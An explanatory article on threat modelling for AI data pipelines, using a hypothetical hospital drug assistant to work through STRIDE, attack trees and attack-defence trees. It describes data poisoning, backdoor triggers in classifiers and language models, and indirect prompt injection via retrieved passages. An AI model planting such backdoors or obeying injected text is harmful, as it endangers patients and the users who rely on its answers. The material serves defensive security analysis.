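# Threat modelling for data pipelines that feed AI systems

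## What the pipeline does and what a threat model asks of it

A data pipeline is the chain of steps that collects, moves, parses, stores and serves data to an AI system. The system may learn from that data in training or look it up when someone asks a question. Either way, a person who can change the data can change what the system does without touching its code. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published with American, Australian, New Zealand and British partner agencies, starts from the premise that models learn their decision logic from data, so an attacker who manipulates the data also manipulates the logic.

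Threat modelling is a structured way to work out how a system could be attacked and decide what to defend first. It produces a threat model, a written account of what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it, by which routes, and what the organisation does about each threat. Security engineers developed the method for ordinary software, with tools such as attack trees and the STRIDE checklist of threat types, and later applied it to the data that feeds AI systems.

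A hypothetical hospital runs a drug-information assistant. The assistant's pipeline collects manufacturers' bulletins from the web, along with pages that hospital staff edit. It parses both into records with five fields (drug, dose, unit, source, date) and stores them in a search index. When a clinician asks a question, the software retrieves five passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Every night, the hospital also uses the same records to retrain a classifier, a model that labels prescriptions as usual or unusual and flags the unusual ones for a pharmacist.

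### From the source to the store

The hospital has very little control over its sources. A manufacturer writes the bulletin, and whoever runs the manufacturer's website decides what appears at a particular address on any given day. The staff pages are different because employees log in to edit them. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) classes a system's sources as open, authenticated or internal, and counts untrusted suppliers as open along with the public internet. The scheme gives each system one value, so the hospital, which has a mixture of sources, should probably take the rating of its least controlled one. Pipelines that gather training data have the same mixture on a larger scale. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) shows a pipeline that includes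 data hubs such as Kaggle, which offer datasets for download, and sites such as Wikipedia, whose users write and edit the content.

The next stage is transport, in which the hospital's collector, a program that visits a list of web addresses, requests a page and accepts the response over networks that neither the hospital nor the manufacturer owns. Once the collector accepts the data, it is under the hospital's control. A point where data passes from one party's control to another's is a trust boundary, and this is the most exposed one in the example.

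Parsing turns the page into a record: levothyroxine, 50, microgram, manufacturer's bulletin, 3 March 2026. Validation then checks the record's form, for instance that the dose is a number and the unit is on an approved list. It doesn't check whether the values are true, so a dose wrongly given as 500 instead of 50 would pass. An outsider's text comes to look like the hospital's own record at this stage, even though the hospital's engineers control all the code and no data passes from one party to another.

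Analysts disagree about how much attention storage deserves. Nouyep and colleagues split the intake of documents into acquisition, preprocessing and indexing because, in their view, only acquisition is exposed to outsiders. The other two stages are internal, and an attacker reaches them indirectly, through what came in earlier. The NSA guidance takes a wider view. It traces threats both to data that third parties collect and to data that its new owner protects too little after ingestion, and it recommends that the owner guard against insiders and intruders from the moment the data arrives. The wider view is safer for the hospital, because database administrators, backup software and anyone who steals their passwords can all rewrite a record that passed every check on the way in. The step into storage therefore needs its own trust boundary.

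### Two ways into a model

In training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. This is how the hospital's classifier learns which doses are usual for which drug. After training, it no longer uses the records. Their influence is spread across its numbers, so there is no entry that an engineer could find and delete. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that engineers have to retrain the model from scratch or from a saved copy to remove a record's influence exactly.

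The assistant's language model was also trained on data from sources the hospital has never seen, before the hospital acquired the model. The NSA guidance calls for developers of such models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. This certification is useful, but it cannot cover poisoned data that nobody has discovered.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead fetches stored passages and gives them to a language model along with the question, so that new facts reach the answer without retraining. *SeCon-RAG* (2025), a paper on defending such systems, describes the procedure. An embedding model E converts the question q and every document d into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the texts, so that software can find similar texts by comparing numbers. The retriever computes a similarity score, sim(E(q), E(d)), for each document and keeps the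 k highest-scoring documents, written D_k(q). The language model F then receives the question and these documents and produces the answer, F(q, D_k(q)). A search index stores the passages with their embeddings, which the pipeline normally computes in advance.

The hospital's system retrieves the five highest-ranked passages (k = 5), so an accurate bulletin that ranks sixth has no effect on the answer. The ranking score measures how similar a passage is to the question, not whether it is true, current or authoritative. The embedding also does not record who wrote the text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) states that systems can lose provenance, the record of where data came from and who changed it, in the vector search, and lists preserving it as a research problem. The hospital's records have a source field, but the ranking does not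 use it, so it can help only afterwards, if the developers pass it along with the passage.

Retrieved passages are added to a prompt that also holds the developers' instructions. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data arrive through the same channel. They compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text that should be data as a command. The model may therefore follow a sentence in a retrieved bulletin as if it were an instruction, which is the basis of indirect prompt injection. Nouyep and colleagues single out two trust boundaries as essential in a RAG system, the point where outside documents enter and the point where retrieved passages join the prompt.

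The two routes also differ in when a false record takes effect and how long the effect lasts. The record can shape the assistant's answers as soon as it is in the index, and stops doing so once someone deletes it. It reaches the classifier only at night, and its effect there lasts until engineers retrain the classifier without it.

### Four questions and a drawing

Most current threat modelling follows four questions, worded here as in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024). The team first asks "What are we working on?" and usually answers with a diagram. It then asks "What can go wrong?" to search for threats, and "What are we going to do about it?" to decide on a response to each. Finally, it asks "Did we do a good job?" to review its own analysis.

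Shostack, who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, objects to the common variant "What are we building?". He argues that it brings in the whole system, including finished parts that are hard to change, and leads the team to revisit old decisions. He wants each team to study the part it is working on now. For data pipelines, that advice has a drawback. A false dose does no harm in the parser, where the parsing team would look for it, but causes harm when it appears in an answer, two teams further along. Shostack accepts that some threats are visible only in the whole system, but he thinks a wider view leaves a smaller share of findings that anyone can act on. A sensible compromise would be for all the teams to share one drawing of the entire flow and analyse in detail only the part that is changing.

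The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by a group of practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system. For pipelines the usual representation is a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's sources, processes, stores and flows, with its trust boundaries marked. The hospital's diagram has two sources, the manufacturers' websites and the staff editors. Data from the websites goes through the collector to the parser, which also receives the staff pages. The parser's output goes through the embedding step to the only store, the search index. Five passages go from the index to the language model, which also receives the clinician's question and returns an answer. The records also go from the index to the nightly training job, which produces the classifier. Data crosses a trust boundary in five places.

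| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Who controls it before | Who controls it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Manufacturers' bulletins | The manufacturer, its web host and the networks in between | The hospital's pipeline team |
| Staff | Edited pages | The employee who is logged in | The pipeline team |
| Storage | Parsed records | The pipeline team | The administrators of the search index |
| Prompt | Five retrieved passages | The index administrators | The assistant's developers |
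| Training | All records | The index administrators | The team that trains the classifier |

Clinicians' questions and prescriptions also come from outside, but they add nothing to the stored data. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise leaves out attacks that stay within the user's prompt.

The drawing shows that the bulletins and the staff pages merge at the parser, after which only the source field tells them apart. It also shows that a single store feeds both models, so a false dose could mislead the assistant and train the classifier to treat the resulting prescription as normal.

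### What can go wrong, and at whose hands

Security analysts sort harms by the property an attack violates. A breach of confidentiality exposes information to people who should not have it. A breach of availability stops people from getting timely and reliable service, as when an attacker plants passages that make the assistant refuse to answer. A breach of integrity makes the system work against its purpose and produce what the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues call confidentiality "privacy", and for generative AI they add a fourth category, misuse, in which someone gets around the limits the system's owner has set.

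Integrity applies to the data as well as to the system. The NSA guidance defines data integrity in two senses that are easy to confuse, which are whether the data's origin and history make it trustworthy and whether anyone has changed it unexpectedly along the way. A hash, a short code that changes if the data it is computed from changes, can show whether a bulletin has changed since the hospital stored it, but not whether the bulletin was correct at that time.

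Integrity is the main concern for pipelines that feed AI systems. Nouyep and colleagues catalogued 41 risks from 43 publications on RAG; 20 concern integrity alone, 17 confidentiality and one availability, while three span more than one of these categories. Xu and colleagues found that 42 of 64 papers on attacks study attacks on the stored knowledge itself, before retrieval, but only four of 56 papers on defences put their main control at that stage. These counts reflect what researchers choose to study, which may differ from what real attackers do. The hospital's priority hardly depends on them, though, because its bulletins are already public and an hour without the assistant is an inconvenience, while a wrong dose can injure a patient. Confidentiality still matters wherever a clinician types a patient's details into a question.

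Some of these harms need no attacker. A wrong unit is just as dangerous when a software update introduces it. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such flaws from their taxonomy, which makes sense for a catalogue of attacks. A pipeline analyst still has to consider them, because an attacker who notices a fault can trigger it deliberately.

Where there is an attacker, the threat model should record the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget. It should also record how broad the goal is, since an attacker may want one known question answered wrongly or may want to bias every future answer about a drug. Xu and colleagues find broad goals, which also include extracting as much of the stored content as possible, in 31 of the 64 attack papers but only two of the 56 defence papers. A hospital that picks a defence from this literature will mostly find ones designed against narrow goals.

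Access means the parts of a system that an attacker can control or query. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues list control of training data, control of the resources that a model reads at run time, control of the model itself, and the ability to send it queries. In the hospital, anyone who can alter a manufacturer's bulletin has some control over both the training data and the run-time resources, because the same record goes into the nightly training and the index. The attacker does not need an account on any hospital computer. Altering the bulletin in this way is data poisoning, which means placing chosen data where a model will learn from it or retrieve it. The altered bulletin would arrive in the pipeline as an ordinary delivery.

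An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (full knowledge of the system) to black-box (little or no knowledge of its workings), with grey-box cases in between. Analysts assume white-box attackers to test a defence against the worst case, while black-box attacks are the most practical to carry out. Keeping the design secret gives the hospital little protection. Nouyep and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoning a knowledge base succeeded at high rates with black-box access, and Esfandiari and colleagues reject relying on an obscure model architecture as a defence.

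To rank attacks, an analyst needs to know the budget each one requires in money, time and skilled labour, which Vassilev and colleagues do not include among the dimensions they use to classify attacks. Altering one neglected web page and bribing a database administrator might put the same false dose into the index but require very different budgets, and the hospital should normally first close the route that needs the smaller budget.

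The hospital then decides what to do about each threat. Shostack lists the standard risk-management responses: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer. Requiring a pharmacist to approve every changed dose would mitigate the threat from a forged bulletin. Dropping the web sources would eliminate it, but the hospital would get news about drugs more slowly. The hospital might accept that a bulletin sometimes arrives a day late. A contract that makes the manufacturer liable for errors on its site would transfer the financial loss but would not make the patient safer.

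Practitioners differ slightly on the fourth question. The Threat Modeling Manifesto uses the phrase "a good enough job". Shostack thinks this wording is useful for beginners but likely to draw attention away from the long run, because it is hard to say what would be enough. He suggests that a team ask whether its analysis was effective and efficient, then track over the years whether penetration tests (attacks an organisation commissions on itself) and incident reports reveal fewer or milder problems.

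## Attack trees and data-flow analysis, 1999 to 2014

Analysts still use two methods from the 1990s to structure their search for what can go wrong in a system. In STRIDE, they start with a diagram of the system and check each part against six types of threat. To build an attack tree, they take an attacker's goal and break it down into the steps that would achieve it.

### Six threats for each part of the drawing

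STRIDE began as an internal Microsoft memo, *The threats to our products*, in which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) urged every product team to look for six kinds of threat during design: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The memo appeared in a company journal, and the public could not read it for more than a decade (Shostack + Associates, *20 Years of STRIDE*). It defines a threat broadly, as any occurrence that could have an undesirable effect on the system, "malicious or otherwise", and its examples of tampering include data that faulty code has corrupted. A hospital can therefore use the checklist to look for its own software errors as well as attacks.

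The memo described the six threats but left each team to work out where they might occur in its design, and many teams did this by brainstorming. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) reports that brainstorming raised doubts about completeness and repeatability even when experts took part, and that the advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many engineers. Microsoft moved to a procedure called STRIDE per element, which grew out of an unpublished analysis of past vulnerabilities. The procedure is based on the observation that each type of element in a data-flow diagram tends to face certain threats.

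Hernan, Lambert and colleagues published the resulting chart in *Threat Modeling* in 2006. Analysts using it check processes (running programs) for all six threats. They check data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and outside parties for spoofing and repudiation. Shostack adds repudiation for stores that hold logs, because an attacker may delete the evidence there.

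Leaving aside the classifier, the hospital's diagram has three outside parties (the manufacturers' websites, the staff editors and the clinician), five processes, nine flows and one store. The chart therefore gives 3 × 2 + 5 × 6 + 9 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 66 entries. This method normally produces long lists. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for a tiny diagram and adds that many or most of them are not meaningful. The analyst has to decide which threats are meaningful.

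The hospital's parser is a process, so all six STRIDE threats apply to it. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) pairs each threat with the security property it violates, and the table below adds an example of each threat at the parser.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example at the parser |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Another program poses as the collector and hands the parser a page |
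| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters the parser's table of units, so that it writes milligrams for micrograms |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee denies having edited a page, and the parser kept no record of who sent it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The parser's error log exposes unpublished staff pages |
| Denial of service | Availability | A malformed page makes the parser crash every night |
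| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Text in a page runs as code and gains the parser's right to write to the index |

The flow of bulletins from the manufacturers' websites to the collector has only three entries. Someone on the network between them could change a dose (tampering), which an encrypted connection would normally prevent. Someone could read the bulletins on the way (information disclosure), but they are public. Someone could block them (denial of service), which matters if the missing bulletin is a safety warning. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) describes this kind of judgement, in which the analyst decides whether a threat needs mitigation and then chooses a technique, such as access control or encryption against disclosure.

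All three entries concern the connection. Suppose instead that a manufacturer has let its web address lapse and a stranger has registered it. The connection works and delivers the stranger's text unaltered. The analyst will find this threat only under another element, the manufacturer's website, where the chart lists spoofing. The analyst will have more trouble classifying an attack in which someone breaks into the manufacturer's genuine website and changes a dose there. It isn't spoofing, because the site is genuine, nobody has tampered with the flow, and the chart has no tampering entry for outside parties. Hernan and colleagues might reply that a trust boundary already means you don't trust what is on the other side. The hospital would still do well to add an entry for false content from a genuine source. Shostack leaves room for such additions, since he says the chart covers the problems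 for which Microsoft issues updates and doesn't claim that it applies everywhere.

Some data flows stay inside one trust boundary, such as the flow from the parser to the embedding step. Hernan and colleagues recommend analysing such flows with effort in proportion to their exposure. They reject the positions of two imagined analysts, a strict theorist who would skip these flows because everything inside the boundary is trusted, and a practitioner who replies that anything can fail. They also warn that a data store drawn on the same machine may later move to another one, which would make its flow about as exposed as one from outside.

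Those who taught STRIDE were satisfied with it. Microsoft reported in 2012 that every customer engagement had uncovered an insecure design, and Hernan and colleagues found a design issue in nearly every case. Neither account compares STRIDE with another method, so they show that it finds problems but not how many it misses. Universities still teach it, for example in the course chapter *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025).

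### From a goal down to single steps

STRIDE has no rule for ranking threats. Microsoft's method for a time included DREAD, a risk-scoring scheme, but Shostack objected that it added numbers without defining their scales. Attack trees can use quantities with a plain meaning, such as money.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised a method that was not entirely new. Shostack + Associates' *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* points to a 1994 textbook by Ed Amoroso, and Schneier had filed a patent application on attack trees in December 1996. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal. Below it are sub-goals, joined by OR if any one of them is enough and by AND if the attacker needs them all. The analyst keeps dividing the sub-goals until only attack steps that need no further breakdown are left. In Schneier's main example, the goal is to open a safe, and one way is to learn the combination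 by eavesdropping. The attacker must both get the owner to say the combination and overhear it, so these two steps are joined by AND.

The analyst then gives each attack step a value and works up the tree. If the value is cost, an OR node takes the lowest of its children's costs, because the attacker can choose the cheapest. An AND node takes the sum of its children's costs.

Suppose an attacker wants to get a false dose into the hospital's search index, and the analysts know of three routes, each requiring two steps. The figures are invented and in dollars.

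| Route | First step | Second step | Total | Total once edits need approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed source domain | Take over a lapsed web address that the collector still visits: 200 | Publish a forged bulletin there: 50 | 250 | 250 |
| Stolen write access to the index | Obtain an administrator's credentials: 2,000 | Write the false record: 100 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Edited staff page | Get an edit onto the page: 20 | Make the false entry pass for a colleague's work: 150 | 170 | 650 |

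The three routes are alternatives, so the cost of the goal is min(250, 2,100, 170) = 170 dollars. The hospital now requires a second employee to approve every edit. This raises the cost of the first step of the staff route from 20 to 500 dollars, and the whole route to 500 + 150 = 650 dollars, an increase of 480. The attacker's cheapest path rises by only 80 dollars, from 170 to 250, because the attacker switches to the lapsed domain.

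Schneier's example of a safe works the same way. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. Raising that person's salary increases the price of the bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest such attack then costs only $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats.

The value of a control also depends on which other controls are in place. If the hospital only removed lapsed addresses from the collector's list, it would gain nothing, because the path through the staff page would still cost 170. If the approval rule were already in place, removing those addresses would raise the cost of the cheapest path from 250 to 650. The hospital should therefore recalculate the whole tree for each combination of controls it is considering.

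Costs also differ between attackers. Schneier insists that analysts combine the tree with knowledge of the likely attackers' skill, money and willingness to take risks. In his example, bored graduate students will rarely resort to bribery or blackmail. Before the approval rule comes in, a hospital employee who edits the staff pages every day pays nothing for the first step of that route, so the whole route costs an insider 150.

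### Probability

An analyst can also ask how likely the attack is to succeed. If the steps succeed or fail independently, which real steps often do not, an AND node multiplies its children's probabilities:

P(AND) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An OR node fails only if every child fails, so its probability is one minus the product of the complements:

P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose the steps of the domain route succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, those of the index route with 0.1 and 0.5, and those of the staff route with 0.6 and 0.5. The routes then succeed with probabilities 0.4, 0.05 and 0.3, and the attacker reaches the goal with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.601.

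This result assumes that the attacker tries all three routes. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, observe that analysts commonly give an OR node the maximum of its children's probabilities instead, assuming that the attacker will pick the most promising option. That gives 0.4 for the hospital, which suits an attacker who will get only one attempt before someone notices. But a collector that fetches pages every night without anyone reading them probably allows an attacker to fail unnoticed and try another route, and the higher figure suits that case.

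### When two trees mean the same thing

Two analysts may draw different trees for the same threats, and Schneier's article gave no formal rule for deciding whether the trees were equivalent. Mauw and Oostdijk supplied one in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005). They define an attack as a multiset of steps, a collection in which the same step may occur more than once. The meaning of a tree is the set of all attacks it allows, called its attack suite, so two trees are equivalent if they have the same suite. The suite of a single step contains one attack, which consists of that step. An OR node collects the attacks of all its children. An AND node takes one attack from each child and merges them, in every possible combination. The hospital's tree has three attacks of two steps each.

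Mauw and Oostdijk then give two rules for redrawing a tree. The first merges an AND directly inside another AND into the outer one. The second splits an AND that contains an OR into separate alternatives. Two trees have the same attack suite exactly when these rules, applied forwards or backwards, turn one into the other.

The second rule sets a condition for bottom-up calculation. Suppose an attacker needs a convincing false text (x) and either a lapsed web address (y) or stolen credentials (z). One analyst draws x AND (y OR z). Another draws (x AND y) OR (x AND z). The calculation should give both analysts the same answer, and for cost it does:

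x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

In general, the operation for AND must distribute over the operation for OR, as addition does over the minimum here. Mauw and Oostdijk also require that neither grouping nor order affects the result of either operation. The minimum skill an attacker needs meets these requirements, with the minimum for OR and the maximum for AND.

The usual formula for probability fails it. If x, y and z each succeed with probability 0.5, the first drawing gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the second gives 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.4375. The first result is right. The second is too high because x appears twice in that drawing and the formula treats the two appearances as independent attempts. Taking the maximum for OR gives 0.25 for both drawings, which is the chance of success along the best single route.

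Mauw and Oostdijk give the defender's cost as a counterexample. A defender can stop one attack by blocking the step that is cheapest to block, and the cost of stopping every attack is calculated by adding up these costs. If blocking x costs 3 and blocking y or z costs 2 each, the first drawing gives min(3, 2 + 2) = 3. The second gives min(3, 2) + min(3, 2) = 4, because the cost is calculated separately for each attack even though blocking x once stops both. An organisation that budgets for each route separately can make the same mistake without drawing a tree.

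Analysts who want to compare routes by the steps they require often look for minimal attacks. A minimal attack is a set of steps that achieves the goal but would fail if the attacker left out any one of them. Oliveira and colleagues give the example of a thief who wants a PIN. The thief can either steal the notebook that contains it, or intercept transactions and exploit weak encryption. Each option is a minimal attack. Taking all three steps also works but is not minimal. Each of the hospital's three routes is a minimal attack.

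None of this records the order of the steps. The hospital's attacker must take over the lapsed address before publishing anything there, but an ordinary AND does not show that. Shortly after 2014, researchers formalised an ordered AND, also called a sequential AND, whose sub-goals the attacker must achieve one after another. Ordering the steps does not change the total cost, but it affects the time. If taking over the address takes three days and publishing the bulletin takes one, the attack lasts three days when the steps run in parallel and four when they are ordered. A defender who knows the order can also watch for the first step, since an alarm there leaves time to prevent the second.

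Mantel and Probst (2019) argue that critics can no longer call attack trees ambiguous, because later work has supplied the semantics that Schneier left out. That work settles how nodes combine, but the meaning of a single node is often still unclear. Oliveira and colleagues cite a published tree for an industrial control system in which one node is labelled only "Database". A reader cannot tell whether an attacker steals, corrupts or switches off the database, and no calculation further up the tree can resolve this.

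### A step that serves two branches

Bottom-up calculation is also difficult when one action helps the attacker in two places. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of an intruder who must pass a turnstile and then a secured door to enter an office. The intruder can pass the turnstile by distracting the guard for $30 or forging a badge for $100, and can get through the door by following an employee in for $80 or using a forged badge, again for $100.

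The bottom-up rule treats the two obstacles separately and adds the cheapest way past each:

min(30, 100) + min(100, 80) = 110

But one forged badge opens both the turnstile and the door. The two minimal attacks are forging a badge, which costs $100, and distracting the guard and following an employee, which costs $30 + $80 = $110. The cheapest attack therefore costs $100. The bottom-up rule missed it because the rule chose the cheapest option at each obstacle separately, and the badge was the more expensive option at both.

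If the intruder can reuse the badge, $100 is right. If the turnstile keeps it, the intruder needs a second badge for the door and $110 is right. Mauw and Oostdijk's multisets fit the second case because they count a step each time it occurs. The analyst has to decide which case matches the building, and the drawing alone may not show it.

Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg handle both readings in one framework. For the reusable badge, their method passes four costs up the tree: $0 to pass neither obstacle, $30 for the turnstile alone, $80 for the door alone and $100 for both. The final AND requires the intruder to pass both, so it selects the $100.

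In a data pipeline, it is usually realistic to treat an attack step as reusable, because stolen credentials can work many times. Suppose an attacker wants to insert a false dose into a hospital's data and delete the log entry that would reveal it, and one administrator's account allows both. An analyst who counts the theft of that account twice will overestimate the attacker's cost and think the hospital is safer than it is.

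### Drawing in the defences

In the hospital's cost example, the approval rule appeared only as a changed number, 500 in place of 20. Someone who reads the tree in five years will not know why the step is expensive or whether the rule still matters. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) solves this by adding nodes for defences. An attack node can have a defence attached to it, that defence can have a further attack, and so on at any level of the tree. In the hospital's tree, the attack "get an edit onto the page" would have the defence "a second employee approves every edit". That defence would have the attack "deceive or recruit the approver", at a cost of 480.

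Their own example, a data centre, shows how defences create new openings. Passwords that people could remember were often ordinary words, which attackers guessed from dictionaries. The centre therefore requires strong passwords, but employees write them on notes or reuse them for other accounts. A security guard protects the building but carries keys to every room, so an intruder might bribe or overpower the guard, or steal the keys. An approver at the hospital creates a similar risk, since anyone who controls that account can officially endorse false edits.

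Defences also cost money. In *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025) compute which combinations of defences are worth considering. They assume that the defender chooses first and that the attacker sees the choice and takes the cheapest path still open. For each combination, they pair the defender's cost with the attacker's resulting cost. They discard a pair if another one costs the defender no more and the attacker at least as much. The remaining pairs form the Pareto front.

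In one example, the attacker can choose between an attack that costs 5 and one that costs 10. The defender can block the first for 4 and the second for 8. Each outcome is written as a pair, with the defender's cost first and the attacker's second. Doing nothing gives (0, 5), and blocking the cheaper attack gives (4, 10). Blocking only the more expensive one gives (8, 5), which wastes money because the attacker would choose the cheaper attack anyway. Blocking both gives (12, ∞), where the infinity means only that the tree contains no further attack. The Pareto front is therefore (0, 5), (4, 10) and (12, ∞).

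Suppose that approving edits costs the hospital 1,000 dollars a year and checking for lapsed addresses costs 100. The hospital's cost and the attacker's cost are then (0, 170) with no control, (100, 170) with the address check alone, (1,000, 250) with approvals alone and (1,100, 650) with both. The address check alone is not worthwhile, because it leaves the attacker's cost unchanged. Once the hospital has paid for approvals, though, spending another 100 dollars on the check raises the attacker's cost by 400. A hospital that judged the two measures separately would probably reject the check.

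The calculation can become slow because, in the worst case, the number of pairs on the front doubles with every additional defence. When branches share steps, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tree. Copae and colleagues nevertheless handled randomly generated trees of up to 325 nodes. Their experiments show that the software can cope with trees of that size, but not that anyone can estimate 325 costs well.

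### Lists and paths

STRIDE lists each threat separately. The hospital's list might include a spoofed website, a parser that accepts any dose in the correct form and an index that keeps whatever the parser sends. A reviewer could reasonably rate each as minor, but together they let a stranger put a false dose into the answer a clinician receives. Kohnfelder and Garg already knew that one small break-in can lead to another, but their six categories provide no way to record the connection. Hernan and colleagues concede that a system can be open to a threat even if each component is safe from it in isolation, and that threats frequently appear only when systems are joined. Such threats matter for data pipelines, which consist almost entirely of joined systems.

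An attack tree shows the path to a goal, but only for the goals that its author thought of. The hospital's tree is about inserting false doses. It has no branch for an attacker who suppresses a genuine safety warning or reads the patient details in clinicians' questions. STRIDE would prompt the analyst to consider both, the first as denial of service on the web flow and the second as information disclosure on the flow of questions. Oliveira and colleagues also find no guidance on how to break a goal down. Schneier advises passing the tree to a colleague for additions and repeating this, over several months if necessary, but admits that there is "always the chance that you forgot about an attack".

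Microsoft combined the methods early on. Hernan and colleagues describe ready-made trees, one for each STRIDE threat to each type of element, whose lowest nodes serve as questions for the analyst. In their example, a company collects sales figures from its staff, and the first question about tampering with a data flow is whether the flow is protected against replay, the resending of a valid message. By asking it, they found that a salesperson could submit the same genuine figures twice to win a prize, which their analysis had missed until then. The question is also useful to the hospital, because an attacker could resend a manufacturer's authentic bulletin from years ago with its valid digital signature, a code that shows who approved the text and that nobody has changed it since. If the recommended dose has changed in the meantime, the bulletin is dangerous, and only a check of its date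 would catch it.

*Attack Trees* (2014), a chapter of Shostack's threat-modelling textbook, presents trees as a way to find threats, organise threats found by other means, or both. Organising is probably the better use for the hospital. Its analysts could first work through the 66 entries, then list the attacker's possible goals and place each credible entry as a step under the goals it serves. If an entry fits under none of the goals, they should check whether they have missed one before dismissing the entry.

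## Poisoned training data enters the threat model, 2006 to 2025

None of the 66 STRIDE entries covers the hospital's classifier, although anyone who can add a record to the index can influence the classifier's nightly training. Researchers described this kind of attack in 2006, and Microsoft added it to its threat modelling guidance in 2019. In 2025, a large experiment sharply lowered the estimate of how much false data an attacker needs to plant a simple backdoor in a language model.

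### Early attacks on learning systems

By 2006 engineers were using machine learning in spam filters and in intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of a break-in. These systems learn from messages and traffic, and attackers can send both. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks by three properties. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack probes the finished model. A targeted attack aims at a few particular inputs, while an indiscriminate attack aims at any input that will serve. An integrity attack tries to make intrusions pass as normal, while an availability attack tries to cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. A stranger who gets the hospital's classifier to accept one dangerous dose of one drug by changing its training data carries out a causative, targeted integrity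 attack.

Barreno and colleagues also calculated the attacker's effort against a very simple detector. It takes the average of the traffic it has seen and treats anything within a fixed distance of that average as normal. When it retrains, it learns only from traffic that it already considers normal. An attacker can still place points just inside the edge, so that the average creeps towards the intrusion the attacker wants to get through. If the detector starts with N clean points and the attacker wants to move its centre by D times its radius, the number of attack points M must satisfy

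M ≥ N × (e^D − 1)

A shift of one radius takes at least 1,719 attack points with 1,000 clean points, and at least 3,437 with 2,000. The model is meant as an illustration and assumes that every new point comes from the attacker, but it shows why a large data set looked like protection. An older result by Kearns and Li, cited in the same paper, proves that a learner can in general keep its error below ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training points. For an error of 5%, that is about 4.8% of the data.

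A single poisoned example can do a lot of damage when the training set is small. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary, on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell, for example, a 7 from a 1. They then added one image, adjusted step by step in whichever direction most increased the classifier's error. In the runs they present, the error rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. A randomly chosen image with the wrong label did much less harm.

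Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the training data. They call this generally unrealistic, although an attacker could use similar data instead. One attack image in about 100 is also roughly 1% of the data, and in repeated runs the error grew with the percentage of attack points. The result therefore did little to challenge the habit of measuring poison as a share of the training data.

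In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a different attacker, a company that trains a model for a customer or offers a ready-made one for download. The customer tests the model on images the company has never seen and accepts it if it is accurate enough. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to recognise American traffic signs and added training images of stop signs that carried a small sticker and were labelled as speed-limit signs. The resulting models misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker. On ordinary signs, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without these images. The researchers then photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

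The sticker is a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also retrained such a model on clean images of Swedish signs, as a customer might. The new model averaged 74.9% accuracy on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker, so retraining weakened the backdoor without removing it.

### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

Poisoning can serve three purposes, and an ordinary accuracy test reacts differently to each.

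| Type | What the attacker wants | Effect on an ordinary accuracy test | Example in the hospital's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Errors of all kinds | Accuracy falls | It flags so many normal prescriptions that pharmacists start to ignore it |
| Targeted poisoning | A wrong result for chosen inputs | Little change, unless the test includes those inputs | It accepts ten times the usual dose of levothyroxine |
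| Backdoor | A wrong result whenever a trigger is present | Little or no change | It accepts any dose if the unit has a certain rare spelling |

To degrade a model generally, an attacker needs enough false examples to outweigh the true examples of the same thing. The hospital has many genuine records with ordinary doses of common drugs, and each one counteracts the attacker's false records. A backdoor may need only a few examples. If no genuine record contains the rare spelling, nothing in the genuine data contradicts the rule that this spelling means "usual", so the classifier can learn the rule and keep everything else it has learned.

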